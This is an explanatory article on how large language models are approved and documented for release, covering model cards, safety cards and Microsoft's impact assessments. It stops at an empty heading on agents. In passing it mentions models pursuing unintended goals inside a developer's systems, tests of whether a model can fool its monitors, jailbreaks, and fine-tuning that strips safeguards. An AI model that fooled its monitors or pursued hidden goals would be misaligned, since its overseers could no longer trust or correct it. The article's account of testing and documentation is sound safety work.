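# Release templates and required documentation for large language models

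## How a language model is approved and documented for release

A large language model is a program that a developer trains on vast amounts of text until it can answer questions, write, and carry out tasks on a computer. Training produces a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, which nobody outside the company can use yet. The release process is the series of steps between the end of training and the model's availability to users. Many developers now use a release template, a fixed list of questions, tests and approvals that staff must complete before the model is released. Some templates can stop a launch, while others only document one that would have happened anyway.

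### What counts as a release

The simplest release is a new model under a new name, but an update to a model that people already use is also a release. The developer may replace the weights behind an existing product name, or keep the weights and rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Users may not notice either change. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose, including one on whether they publish a change log and another on their rules for numbering and retiring versions.

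A developer can also change who may use a model, or how, without changing the model itself. OpenAI first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 through its own interface, then opened an API (application programming interface) seven months later (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). An API lets other people's software send requests to a model. This brings in downstream developers, the people and firms that build products on a model someone else made, and their products may involve uses that the first round of tests didn't cover.

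Internal use is the easiest kind of release to overlook because there is no public launch. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Testing a model just before its public launch is too late to address some of the dangers of internal use. The independent evaluator METR lists three in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025): thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model, and the model may pursue unintended goals while it works on the company's own systems. METR therefore wants developers to test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, though it still considers tests before public release necessary.

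There is no settled definition of an internally deployed model. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) bases its definition on the model's task, so a model counts if it does privileged work such as generating training data or evaluating other models, even if the public can use it too. That seems the better definition for a release form, since much of the danger comes from what the model can access inside the company.

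A developer cannot undo the release of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, run and retrain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) contrasts this with a model that a company hosts itself, where the company can tighten the filters, cut off an abusive customer or switch the model off. Hosting sites can delete their copies of published weights, but private copies remain, and users can train the safeguards away. A fair test therefore has to account for what users could turn the model into. Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained versions of them adversarially to see how dangerous a hostile user could make them. It reported that even these versions stayed below its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on AI risks.

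### From fully closed to fully open

Solaiman sorted the systems that developers had publicised between 2018 and 2022 into six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. Greater openness let outsiders audit and study a system and kept power from concentrating in a few rich companies, but it left the developer with less control over misuse. The best-known staged release was GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI put out in 2019 in four sizes over nine months, while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. A staged release depends on the weights not leaking early. Stability AI meant to host its image generator Stable Diffusion for a while before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

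Staging is a schedule that a developer can combine with almost any degree of access. The range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* omits staging and draws finer distinctions elsewhere. The examples below come from that range, except GPT-J, which is an example from Solaiman.

| Level of access | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Flamingo (Google) |
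| Hosted | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| API | Send it requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| API with fine-tuning | Also train it further for their own needs | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open-weight | Download it and run it on their own machines | Llama 4 (Meta) |
| Weights, data and code, with restrictions | Also study how the developer built it, under a licence that limits use | BLOOM (BigScience) |
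| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use | GPT-J (EleutherAI) |

BLOOM was one of Solaiman's examples of full openness in 2023. It now sits a step lower because of its licence.

These levels describe only what is available. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) uses "access" to mean whether people have the money, hardware and skill to use what is available. Anyone who accepted the licence could download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it took at least eight specialist chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers.

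### The usual steps

The process starts when staff set aside one exact version of the model, called the candidate, for testing. They must keep it unchanged because test results for one version may not hold for the next.

Capability tests measure what the candidate model can do, including harmful tasks such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Large developers usually have a safety framework, a standing policy on which severe risks they test for and how they respond. It sets capability thresholds in advance, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. Meta's framework rules out release at its "high" level and stops development at "critical", whereas some other companies will release a model that has crossed a threshold once the matching safeguards are in place. Test scores are weaker evidence than they may appear. *Open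 Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that the tests measure ability, which is only one factor in risk, and that testers may give the model less computing time, fewer attempts or worse tools than later users will.

Safety tests examine how the model behaves, such as whether it refuses a dangerous request or gives reckless medical advice. Staff may compare its answers with a behaviour specification, the developer's written statement of the principles its models should follow. They also use red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or cause harm and adapt their attacks as they go. Finding no problems this way does not show that the risk is low, because the choice of testers, the number of rounds and the tools available to the model can all change the result. Some tests are launch-blocking evaluations, meaning that a failure stops or delays the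 release, but for many others staff just record the score and proceed.

The developer then adds safeguards to limit harm from the model: training it to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting access, and monitoring use. Staff then need to test again, because the earlier results came from a system without these protections. Risk-management standards treat this process as a loop, so if the risk is still too high after the second assessment, the developer either adds more safeguards and tests again or cancels the release.

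The developer then writes up the results in a model card or system card. A model card, a format that dates from 2019, is a structured document published with a model. It states the model's intended uses, test results and limits. A system card is usually longer and describes the model as deployed, including its safety tests and safeguards and often the reasons for release. Companies use the two labels loosely, so a document's title doesn't reliably indicate what it contains.

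The write-up goes to a named person or committee, whose recorded approval, called sign-off, is required before the model can be released. Who must sign off can depend on the level of risk. NVIDIA scores the risk of its models from 1 to 5. At the lowest levels, its engineering teams only document their test results. At level 4, the head of a business unit must approve a detailed risk assessment, and at level 5 the approval must come from an independent committee.

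After sign-off, many developers release the model in stages, first to a small group and then to larger ones, so that they can still reverse the release easily. Monitoring continues for as long as people use the model. It depends on usage data, complaints and incident reports. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes the current supply of this information as largely voluntary and fragmented.

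### Record, gate and disclosure

The paperwork from these steps can serve as a record, a gate or a disclosure. As a record, it lets staff look up what their colleagues tested and why they chose as they did. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats and 22 empirical studies, and found that people who don't record this during development lose time and make mistakes when they try to reconstruct it. As a gate, the paperwork must be complete and its answers acceptable before the model is released. In the *Manage* part of its risk guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls for this decision, a determination of whether a system's "development or deployment should proceed". As a disclosure, the paperwork informs users, buyers or regulators.

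One document often does all three badly, mainly because its readers need different things. A text for the public tends to be too thin for the manager who must decide on the release. A text for engineers is hard for other readers to understand. In one study that Winecoff and Bogen cite, many non-technical practitioners could not correctly identify a model's basic purpose from its documentation. An engineer who expects lawyers and journalists to see the form also has a reason to omit a known weakness. Some facts should also stay private. Delaney and colleagues want developers to describe their protections against malicious employees in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public version could guide such an employee.

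Outdated parts of a combined document are also hard to spot. If a company replaces the model underneath a chatbot, the description of the chatbot may still look correct while the test results beside it no longer apply. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* (AI Research Center, 2026) recommends separate, dated records for the model, the system and each test, with a single public document on top if readers prefer one. Separate records take more work, though. Winecoff and Bogen found that staff under time pressure already copy answers from old forms and leave questions blank, and three forms give them more to copy. Separate records seem worth the extra work for a large release, but less clearly so for a weekly update.

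### What the documents describe

A release document may cover the developer's practices, safeguards, design principles or test results, and readers easily confuse them. Practices are what the staff do, and Charnock and colleagues suggest asking what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would also ask how the developer has stress-tested its safeguards, for instance by trying to get the model to fool its monitors. Design principles concern intended behaviour, so readers can ask which behaviours the developer permits, restricts and prohibits. For test results, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* includes the demanding question of whether outsiders can get the code and prompts needed to repeat the risk tests.

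A good answer on one of these subjects is weak evidence of good answers on the others. For example, a company can publish admirable principles without measuring whether its model follows them, or list a filter that nobody has tried to break.

### A small release, worked through

Gates are useful for modest products too. *LLM Readiness Harness* (2026) describes product teams' quality checks as often ad hoc, so a new version can get worse without anyone noticing. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) reports on an automatic gate that tests each build of a marketing chatbot on five measures: task success, memory of the conversation, speed, safety and the citing of sources. The gate promotes a build that passes on all five, rejects one that falls far short on any, and holds anything in between for engineers to examine. Over 38 runs it rejected two builds. It would have let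 both through without the measure on citing sources, so in this case the choice of what to measure mattered more than how strict the other pass marks were.

In an invented example, a company that sells power tools runs a support chatbot on another developer's model. Version 3.3 of the chatbot keeps the same model but has a new system prompt that makes the answers shorter. The product manager fills in a ten-line form.

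| Line | First answer for version 3.3 | Effect on the release |
|---|---|---|
| 1. What changed | New system prompt; same model | Records only |
| 2. Who gets it | Existing customers, same website | Records only |
| 3. Support questions answered correctly (minimum 80%) | 182 of 200 (91%) | Stops it below the minimum |
| 4. Dangerous requests refused (minimum 95%) | 186 of 200 (93%) | Stops it below the minimum |
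| 5. New dangerous abilities | None: same model, no new software tools | Any "yes" stops it until a full review |
| 6. Filters retested with this version | Yes | "No" stops it |
| 7. Sample of chats against the behaviour specification | 9 of 200 answers left out a safety warning | Records only |
| 8. Known limits, for the help page | Weak on tools sold before 2015 | Records only |
| 9. Rollout and way back | 5% of customers for three days; version 3.2 on standby | Stops it if there is no way back |
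| 10. Sign-off | Awaiting the head of customer support | Stops it until signed |

The team stops the update because of the refusal score. They find that an instruction to decline certain requests was cut from the new prompt to shorten it. They restore the instruction and rerun every test, since the candidate is now a different version. The chatbot now refuses 194 of 200 dangerous requests, or 97%. The head of customer support signs off, and the first 5% of customers get version 3.3.

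They also get answers with missing safety warnings, a problem that appeared in both samples. Line 7 of the form had to be filled in, but no number entered there could block the release, so the head of customer support broke no rule by signing. The company could make the line a launch-blocking evaluation by setting a limit of, say, two missing warnings in 200 chats, but it would then have to accept occasional delays to harmless updates.

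## The model card: a fill-in template for openly shared models

A model card discloses information about a model but sets no conditions for its release. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed it for machine learning in general, as a one- to two-page document that developers would publish with each trained model. Organisations were already using such models in hiring, medicine and policing, and errors came to light only after they had affected people. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, found that commercial face recognition software failed to detect her face. She later showed with other researchers that such systems made more errors on darker-skinned women. Buyers got little warning of such errors from the documentation, if there was any.

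Mitchell and colleagues expected developers to publish the card after a review found that the model's likely benefits outweighed its risks. The card itself has no passing scores and no line for sign-off.

### The nine sections

| Section | What the developer enters | Reason for it |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact | Users can spot conflicts of interest and match known bugs to a version |
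| Intended use | Main uses and users; uses that are out of scope | It works like the warning label on a toy |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and surroundings that could affect performance; which of these the tests covered | Readers can see which relevant factors nobody tested |
| Metrics | Measures of performance, cut-off scores, margins of error | Different people care about different errors |
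| Evaluation data | Test datasets, why the developer chose them, how staff prepared them | Outsiders can check the results if the data are public |
| Training data | The same details or, if the data are secret, at least the mix of groups | Users get clues to biases the model may have learned |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors | An average can hide a failure |
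| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, effects on health or safety, possible harms, steps taken against them | Developers have to think about harms, even ones they cannot solve |
| Caveats and recommendations | Untested groups, further tests needed, advice to users | Some concerns fit nowhere else |

The metrics section matters because a model can look good or bad depending on which errors the reader cares about. In Mitchell and colleagues' example of a surveillance system, the operators want few missed matches, while the people under surveillance want few false ones. A developer who reports only one of these rates in effect favors one group's concerns over the other's.

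### Results broken down by group

Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted model cards to report results separately by group, including combinations such as age and sex together. They illustrate the need for combinations with a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries and the Black employees were men in factory jobs, so checking the figures by sex and then by race would not have revealed the problem.

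Their first sample card describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. It gives several error rates, two of which are:

- false negative rate = real smiles that the model missed ÷ all real smiles
- false discovery rate = wrong "smiling" labels ÷ all "smiling" labels

Men overall had the higher false negative rate. Older men had a much higher false discovery rate than any other group, meaning that when the model labelled an older man as smiling, it was more often wrong. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the model might suit an app that picks out fun moments from a photo album, but perhaps not one for a diverse audience. According to the card, the test photographs also had no labels for race or skin type, so nobody could check the factor behind Buolamwini's complaint.

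The second sample card covers a tool that scores online comments for toxicity. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 did much better. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a card at launch might have exposed the problem sooner.

Results for both of these models are easy to break down by group because each model does one narrow job. The developer of a large language model, which does thousands of jobs, must first decide which of them to test by group. Many don't try, and Hugging Face, the website where most developers share open models, acknowledges in its guide to the template that developers mostly use the results section for overall benchmark scores.

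Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card's accuracy depends on the honesty of whoever writes it. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results. They also wanted outside audits and adversarial testing.

### From a paper to a form on a website

Timnit Gebru, one of the model card's authors, had already proposed datasheets for datasets with other colleagues in 2018. According to *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024), a datasheet records what a dataset contains, how its makers collected and processed it, and what it is for. A two-page model card has no room for this history of the data, but it can link to a datasheet.

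Hugging Face turned the model card into a reusable template. The site hosted more than 2.6 million public models on 28 February 2026 (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Learning From the Best*). Each model has its own folder, and the card is the "readme" file in it. A developer can click a button to fill that file with the template's headings and placeholders, according to Hugging Face's release checklist.

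Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* gives a prompt for each field and divides the work among three roles. The developer enters the training details and test results. A "sociotechnic", who may be a lawyer or an ethicist, writes about bias and risks. A project organiser describes the uses and answers questions afterwards. One person may play all three roles. An optional section on societal impact covers questions such as whether the model is safe for children.

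The file begins with tags that software can read. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* describes tags for the licence, language, training datasets, test scores, any newer version, and the base model, which is the existing model the developer started from. The site uses these tags for links and search filters, so a user can find every model tagged with a particular base. The guide describes no comparable tags for risks or limitations, apart from a label for models not suitable for all audiences. Developers describe risks and limitations in the free text, where they are harder to search and compare.

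*Building a model card*, from Hugging Face's course for developers, states that cards "are not a requirement when publishing models".

People who designed such forms have also described their limits. McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues (2021), in *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models*, developed dataset cards for Hugging Face, and dataset and model cards for GEM, a benchmark for text generation. They warned that an outdated card can lead users to make harmful decisions, and that required documentation can keep out researchers with little money or experience. They also worried that developers would describe a harm instead of fixing it, and wrote that documentation "is not a direct solution to the harms caused by ML systems".

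They could do something about the first problem. The community can edit the dataset cards, and empty sections are marked "More Information Needed" to invite edits. For GEM's model card, they also replaced the usual open question about social impact, which they thought overwhelming, with a smaller task. The developer picks one design choice, describes how it might hurt users and proposes a way to measure that harm. This seems better than an empty box marked "risks", because it is harder to answer with a stock disclaimer.

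### What developers filled in by 2022

The largest close study of these cards is now dated, since its data end in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) collected all 74,970 models then on Hugging Face and found cards for 32,111 (43%). The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. A program then searched each card for keywords that indicated a section, such as "CO2" for environmental impact.

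| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built the model, and rarely how well it worked or where it failed. The shares of cards with training and environmental impact sections were rising, while the shares with limitations and evaluation sections were falling. Software had written about 85% of the environmental impact sections automatically, which takes little effort but works only for facts that a program can measure.

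A filled-in section could still lack detail. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses included any warning against misuse or unsuitable use. Evaluation sections tended to give one overall score per test, the practice Mitchell and colleagues had designed the card to replace.

### The download experiment

Liang and colleagues also tested whether a better card makes a model more popular. They chose 42 well-used models that had no card or one of at most 100 words. A Hugging Face employee who co-wrote the study wrote new cards averaging about 600 words, at roughly 40 minutes each. The team uploaded 26 of them in one week of November 2022 and the other 16 a week later. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they left alone. They estimated the effect by subtracting the change in the 92 models from the change in the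 42, which removes any rise or fall that affected all the models.

In the later batch, downloads rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%) for models with new cards and did not change significantly in the comparison group. In the earlier and larger batch, downloads rose by 2.2% for models with new cards and 2.4% for the others, so the cards made no visible difference.

Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. This is not very convincing, because Thanksgiving fell on 24 November that year, within three weeks of both uploads, and the comparison models were also online over the holiday. With so few models, chance could explain much of the gap between the batches. The experiment is weak evidence that fuller cards attract users, and it did not measure whether anyone used a model more safely after reading its card.

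### Newer counts

Cards have become more common since then. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found cards for 67% of about 1.86 million models, and the median card was 238 words long. Some of the growth may come from software, since many programs now add tags to the card when a developer uploads a model.

Test scores may be better documented than they were in 2022. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found that more than 90% of a sample of 100 cards gave evaluation metrics, while roughly 60% named out-of-scope uses. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) used a program to build a machine-readable inventory of the documentation for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. The fields for limitations, responsible use and environmental impact were often weak or missing. The program may have missed limitations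 described in ordinary prose, so the documentation could be somewhat better than these results suggest.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, found cards for 498 of the 500 most-downloaded models on 11 January 2026. They counted safety content in 376, or 75%. That figure is probably too high, because they searched for keywords, some of which are very common. Their list for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers includes "capabilities", so a card that merely advertised a model's capabilities would count as having safety content.

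Wu and colleagues compared the most popular tenth of 66,909 models with the least popular 80% and found that the popular models had longer cards with more code examples. But among the 500 models Chae and colleagues studied, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in the number of safety keywords. Code examples help people use a model, so developers who want users have a reason to write them, but they have no such reason to describe how the model fails. Safety content depended more on the developer. Cards from Meta and Google had many of the keywords, while those for Alibaba's Qwen models had few.

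### Why open weights are harder to document

A hosted model has one current version, and the company that runs it can correct the card when the model changes. Other people change an open-weight model by fine-tuning it on their own data, then publish the result for others to fine-tune again. Models at least two such steps from the original receive 7% of downloads on Hugging Face, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025).

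Each step can weaken the safeguards and make the old test results obsolete, and the documentation often gets worse too. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) cites a finding that cards within a family of related models tend to get shorter and to rely more on templates or automatically generated text. The original developer can't fix the cards because it has no control over the copies.

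Chae and colleagues point to a less visible gap, which they call hidden heritage. A developer may train a new model on text generated by another company's model, or use that other model to grade the new one's answers. The new model can then pick up the other's biases and refusal habits without sharing any of its weights. The base-model tag doesn't cover this influence, and developers rarely mention it in the card.

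Of the 500 models, 61% came with permissive open-source licences, which allow almost any use. Some developers also publish an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, but a policy that forbids what the licence allows may be unenforceable. For example, Alibaba releases most Qwen models under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and has a separate usage policy that the cards don't mention. European law exempts many open-source models from its documentation requirements, so the model card, which is voluntary, may be the only document a user gets.

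### A safety card for open-weight models

Chae and colleagues propose a separate safety card, to go with a use policy and a licence rewritten for models. It has these parts:

- **Identity and setting:** the version, the computing power used in training, the software tools the model can use, its intended uses, and whether others are likely to fine-tune it.
- **Heritage:** the base model, any other models that supplied training data or feedback, and which abilities or habits they influenced.
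- **Alignment:** each stage of training meant to shape behaviour, whether people or another model gave the feedback, and who did the red teaming.
- **Observed safety behaviour:** responses to direct harmful requests, rephrased requests, role-play, gradual escalation and jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat the safeguards), with the size and date of the test.
- **Open-weight risks:** how much effort it took testers to remove the safeguards, and by what method.
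- **Known gaps:** specific failures, and what nobody has tested.
- **Notice to later developers:** the results apply to this version only, and anyone who modifies the model must update or replace the card.
- **Related documents:** links to the use policy and licence, and whether they agree with the card.

Safety benchmark scores are optional in the template by Chae and colleagues, who consider it more important to know where a model's behaviour came from. They object to vague, untested warnings such as "may generate harmful content". They still expect numbers where these matter most. For example, their sample answer for direct harmful requests is a refusal rate of 95%.

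One objection to the template is the amount of work it takes to fill in. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards serve technically skilled readers, unlike the privacy notices that consumers ignore. But the problem in 2022 was that writers left most sections of a much shorter form empty. The Hugging Face employee needed only 40 minutes for a card because the work was mostly writing, whereas many of the new fields require new tests. A large company can run those tests, but a student who fine-tunes a model over a weekend probably won't.

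Developers may also describe their own models too favourably. Chae and colleagues argue that this is harder to keep up when the card, policy and licence must be consistent, though one developer usually writes all three. Their other suggestion, outside audits and checks by the hosting site, seems more promising. They have not measured whether the safety card reduces misuse, and list that as future work.

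### The Partnership on AI's checklist

The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil society groups, organizes its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) around actions instead of a document. The guidance, later expanded for open models, lists 15 measures under the headings prevent, detect and respond. Each measure is the responsibility of the original developer, someone who adapts the model, the hosting site or the maker of an app. Model cards appear under just one measure, guidance for downstream developers.

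The checklist is stronger than either card on what developers should do before and after release. It advises them to train their own model towards bad behaviour first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. It also suggests a stricter standard for open models than for hosted ones, and a staged release with an API first and the weights later. After release, developers should watch public forums for misuse and give people a way to report incidents. But the checklist has nothing as detailed as Chae and colleagues' questions about which other models shaped the new one.

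It also suggests that a hosting site could review a model's documentation against published criteria before accepting an upload. This is the only idea in it that would make the model card a condition of upload, and the rest is voluntary advice. The Partnership on AI notes that developers who release many small revisions would face repeated delays, and that the site might start to look like a publisher instead of a neutral platform.

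### One release through both forms

Suppose that in 2026 the invented power-tool company from the previous section decides to publish its own model so that dealers can run it in workshops without an internet connection. It fine-tunes an open-weight model on 40,000 support chats, half of which a commercial chatbot has rewritten for clarity. The product manager fills in the main fields of the Hugging Face template, then some fields from the safety card.

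| Field | First entry | What a dealer's programmer still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| *Hugging Face template* | | |
| Base model | Named and tagged as a fine-tune | Nothing more |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Nothing more |
| Out-of-scope use | Advice on household wiring | Nothing more |
| Training data | 40,000 support chats | That a chatbot rewrote half of them |
| Results | 182 of 200 support questions correct | Results by language and type of tool |
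| Bias, risks and limitations | "May give wrong answers" | What kind of wrong answers, and how often |
| *Safety card* | | |
| Influence of other models | A commercial chatbot rewrote half the chats | Which of its habits carried over |
| Safety tests after fine-tuning | Blank | Whether the model still refuses dangerous requests |
| Effort needed to remove safeguards | Not tested | Whether a few hours of training would do it |

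The team could have filled in a respectable card with the Hugging Face fields alone, but the blank line on the safety card leads them to run a test they had skipped. They had assumed the base model's safeguards were still in place. The base model refuses 194 of 200 dangerous requests, such as one for instructions on disabling a saw's blade guard, but the fine-tuned model refuses only 168. It had learned to be eager to help from the support staff in the old chats. The team adds examples of refusals to the training data and retrains the model. It now refuses 192, or 96%, and the product manager enters that figure on the card.

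Hugging Face would have accepted the model without a card, so no one could have made the company run that test. A month later, a dealer fine-tunes the model on chainsaw manuals and uploads the result with the company's card unchanged. The card still lists a 96% refusal rate, although nobody has tested the fine-tuned model.

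## Microsoft: a required impact assessment and review before release

Hugging Face accepts a model whether or not its developer fills in the card, but Microsoft requires each of its product teams to complete a form called an Impact Assessment and get it approved before development starts. This requirement is part of the Responsible AI Standard, a single set of internal rules that Microsoft has had since 2019 for the AI in its office software, search engine, coding tools and cloud services.

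### From principles to requirements

Microsoft adopted six principles for AI in 2018: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These principles are too broad to test a product against, so the company's Responsible AI Standard divides each one into goals and each goal into required steps. In the post that launched version 2 of the Standard, Microsoft (2022) listed impact assessments, data governance and human oversight as parts of accountability. According to a Microsoft reference guide, more than 30 researchers, lawyers, designers and engineers wrote that version.

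The *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, which Microsoft (2022) published that June, requires the team to complete the Impact Assessment while it is still defining the product's purpose. Each part of the company chooses its reviewers. The team must update the form at least once a year, whenever it adds an intended use, and before the product moves to a new release stage.

A developer usually writes a model card once the model is finished, whereas a team starts its Impact Assessment before the product exists. If the team discovers a serious harm while filling in the assessment, it can still change the design easily. But it has to predict harms at that stage, so the later updates matter as much as the first version.

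### What the team fills in

Microsoft (2022) released the template together with the Standard. These are its main subjects:

| Subject | What the team enters |
|---|---|
| Deployment | How people will reach the system, and whether that will change in the next release |
| Intended uses | Who will use the system, and for what task |
| Fitness for purpose | How the system will solve the problem behind each use |
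| Stakeholders | The people each use affects, with possible benefits and harms for each |
| Fairness | Groups that may get worse service, including combinations such as older women |
| Human oversight | Who will operate, monitor and control the system |
| Data | What data the uses require, and whether existing datasets are suitable |
| Adverse impact | Whether the system falls into a category that needs extra review |
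| Harms and mitigations | Possible harms, with first ideas for reducing them |

Teams using Microsoft's impact assessment template must answer questions 2.1 to 2.8 separately for each intended use, so a product with five uses needs 40 answers. This stops a team from hiding a risky use among harmless ones. This approach suits a product with a few definite uses better than a general chatbot, whose uses nobody can list in full.

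Microsoft's accompanying guide recommends that colleagues work together on the uses, stakeholders, fairness, adverse impact and harms, and it uses a fictional system for allocating healthcare resources as an example. It describes reviewers as helping the team find mitigations. That probably makes teams more willing to admit problems, but reviewers may then have to reject a plan they helped to write.

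Organizations outside Microsoft can also use the *Microsoft Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template*. Callaghan Innovation, a New Zealand government agency, completed one for its GovGPT chatbot. The agency wrote that it would first release the chatbot as a public pilot on its own website and that a standalone site might follow. It listed fluent spoken te reo Māori as a later feature. Under Microsoft's rules, moving from the pilot to a full launch would require an updated assessment.

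### When a product misses its targets

The team also writes its own release criteria, such as a maximum error rate, and tests the product against them. For fairness, it sets a minimum level of performance for every group and a maximum difference between groups. Mitchell and colleagues wanted model cards to report such differences to the public, whereas Microsoft requires the team to look for them before release.

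A missed target doesn't necessarily stop the product. If the tests of human oversight fall short, the team must consult its reviewers and write a plan for managing the gap "until it can be closed". If one group gets worse service, the team must reconsider the design, then document any remaining differences and publish them for customers. The rule on fitness for purpose is stricter, because if the evidence doesn't support an intended use, the team must either stop promoting that use and warn existing customers, fix the problem, or discontinue the system.

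A good argument for this flexibility is that a speech recogniser that works slightly worse for one accent may still be useful to people with that accent, and a rigid rule would keep it from everyone. But the team that wants to launch the product also sets the pass marks, so a lot depends on whether the reviewers are willing to refuse a weak plan.

### Sensitive and restricted uses

Some products also need a review by the Office of Responsible AI, the central team that manages the Standard. A product team must report a Sensitive Use if foreseeable use or misuse of its system could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's examples include software that prioritises access to healthcare and cameras in public spaces that could limit freedom of assembly. The review often adds requirements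 for the product.

Restricted Uses have special rules. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes new Restricted Uses that the company created to cover practices banned under the European Union's AI Act, such as social scoring. Microsoft also added screening questions about these practices to the software that teams use to complete their forms.

The Sensitive Uses team has handled more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026). One was Copilot Health, a service that answers medical questions using a person's health records and data from wearable devices. The reviewers and the product team worried that users would leave out important details, such as a recent long-haul flight when asking about calf pain. The team therefore designed the service to ask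 follow-up questions, and more than 250 clinicians helped test it. Microsoft opened it to selected American adults in May 2026.

### Transparency Notes for customers

The Impact Assessment is an internal document. When Microsoft offers a platform service to outside customers, the team must also publish a Transparency Note. The note covers what the service can do, its intended uses, uses that need extra care, settings that affect performance, and limitations. It also gives evidence of accuracy and explains how far the results apply to untested uses. The team reviews the note every year and whenever the uses, functions, release stage or known performance change.

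A Transparency Note therefore resembles a system card more than a model card. Keeping it separate from the Impact Assessment lets engineers write more frankly in the internal document, but customers can't compare the two to see whether the team left something out of the note.

In 2026, Microsoft introduced templates for application cards and platform cards, and it had published 20 of these cards by the time of that year's report. The cards explain which precautions are Microsoft's responsibility and which are the customer's. Microsoft also revised its model card template to meet new European and Californian rules.

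### The review of generative AI

In 2023 Microsoft added requirements for generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Teams submitted more than 1,300 such products and features for expert review in 2024, and nearly 2,500 in the year to June 2026. That is about ten every working day. The review has these steps:

1. An employee answers a few factual questions about the product, and software selects the requirements that fit its level of risk.
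2. The team maps the risks, for instance by working out how an attacker might misuse the product.
3. The team measures how often the product behaves harmfully.
4. The team manages the risks by adding safeguards, then measures again.
5. Experts from outside the team review the results and may add requirements.
6. The team releases the product, often to a small group first, and keeps monitoring it.

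The image generator MAI-Image-1 went through several rounds of the middle steps. The team first tested the bare model, which produced some harmful pictures. It then switched on filters, attacked the model again and added more detectors. In a last round on child safety, the team noticed that a request for "people jumping on a trampoline" could produce pictures of children the user had not asked for. The team made the filter stricter and accepted that this would also block some harmless pictures.

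Because it has so many products to review, Microsoft relies heavily on automated tests. One AI model simulates a hostile user, another labels the product's answers, and software calculates the share that is harmful. Staff check these labels against human ones. But Microsoft's own researchers have found significant problems with using one AI system to judge another, and with common measures of red teaming, so a good score may not mean that a product is safe. An AI Red Team, independent of the product teams, attacks the riskiest products by hand and with software. It carried out 67 operations in 2024 and more than 100 in 2025, which can cover only a small fraction of the products under review.

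A safeguard may also work only in the setup that the team tested. Phi-4 Multimodal, a small open-weight model, guessed sensitive facts about speakers, such as their country of origin, in 27% of test prompts. A system message telling it not to reduced this to 0.4%. A service that always includes the message keeps this benefit, but someone who downloads the model can leave it out.

Since 2024, teams have completed their documentation in a central workflow tool, and a dashboard lets managers track which teams use it and which requirements they have met. Microsoft reports how many reviews it carries out, but its 2026 account of the release process doesn't give the number of products that reviewers refused or delayed. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how often the review changes a launch decision.

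### What changed for agents

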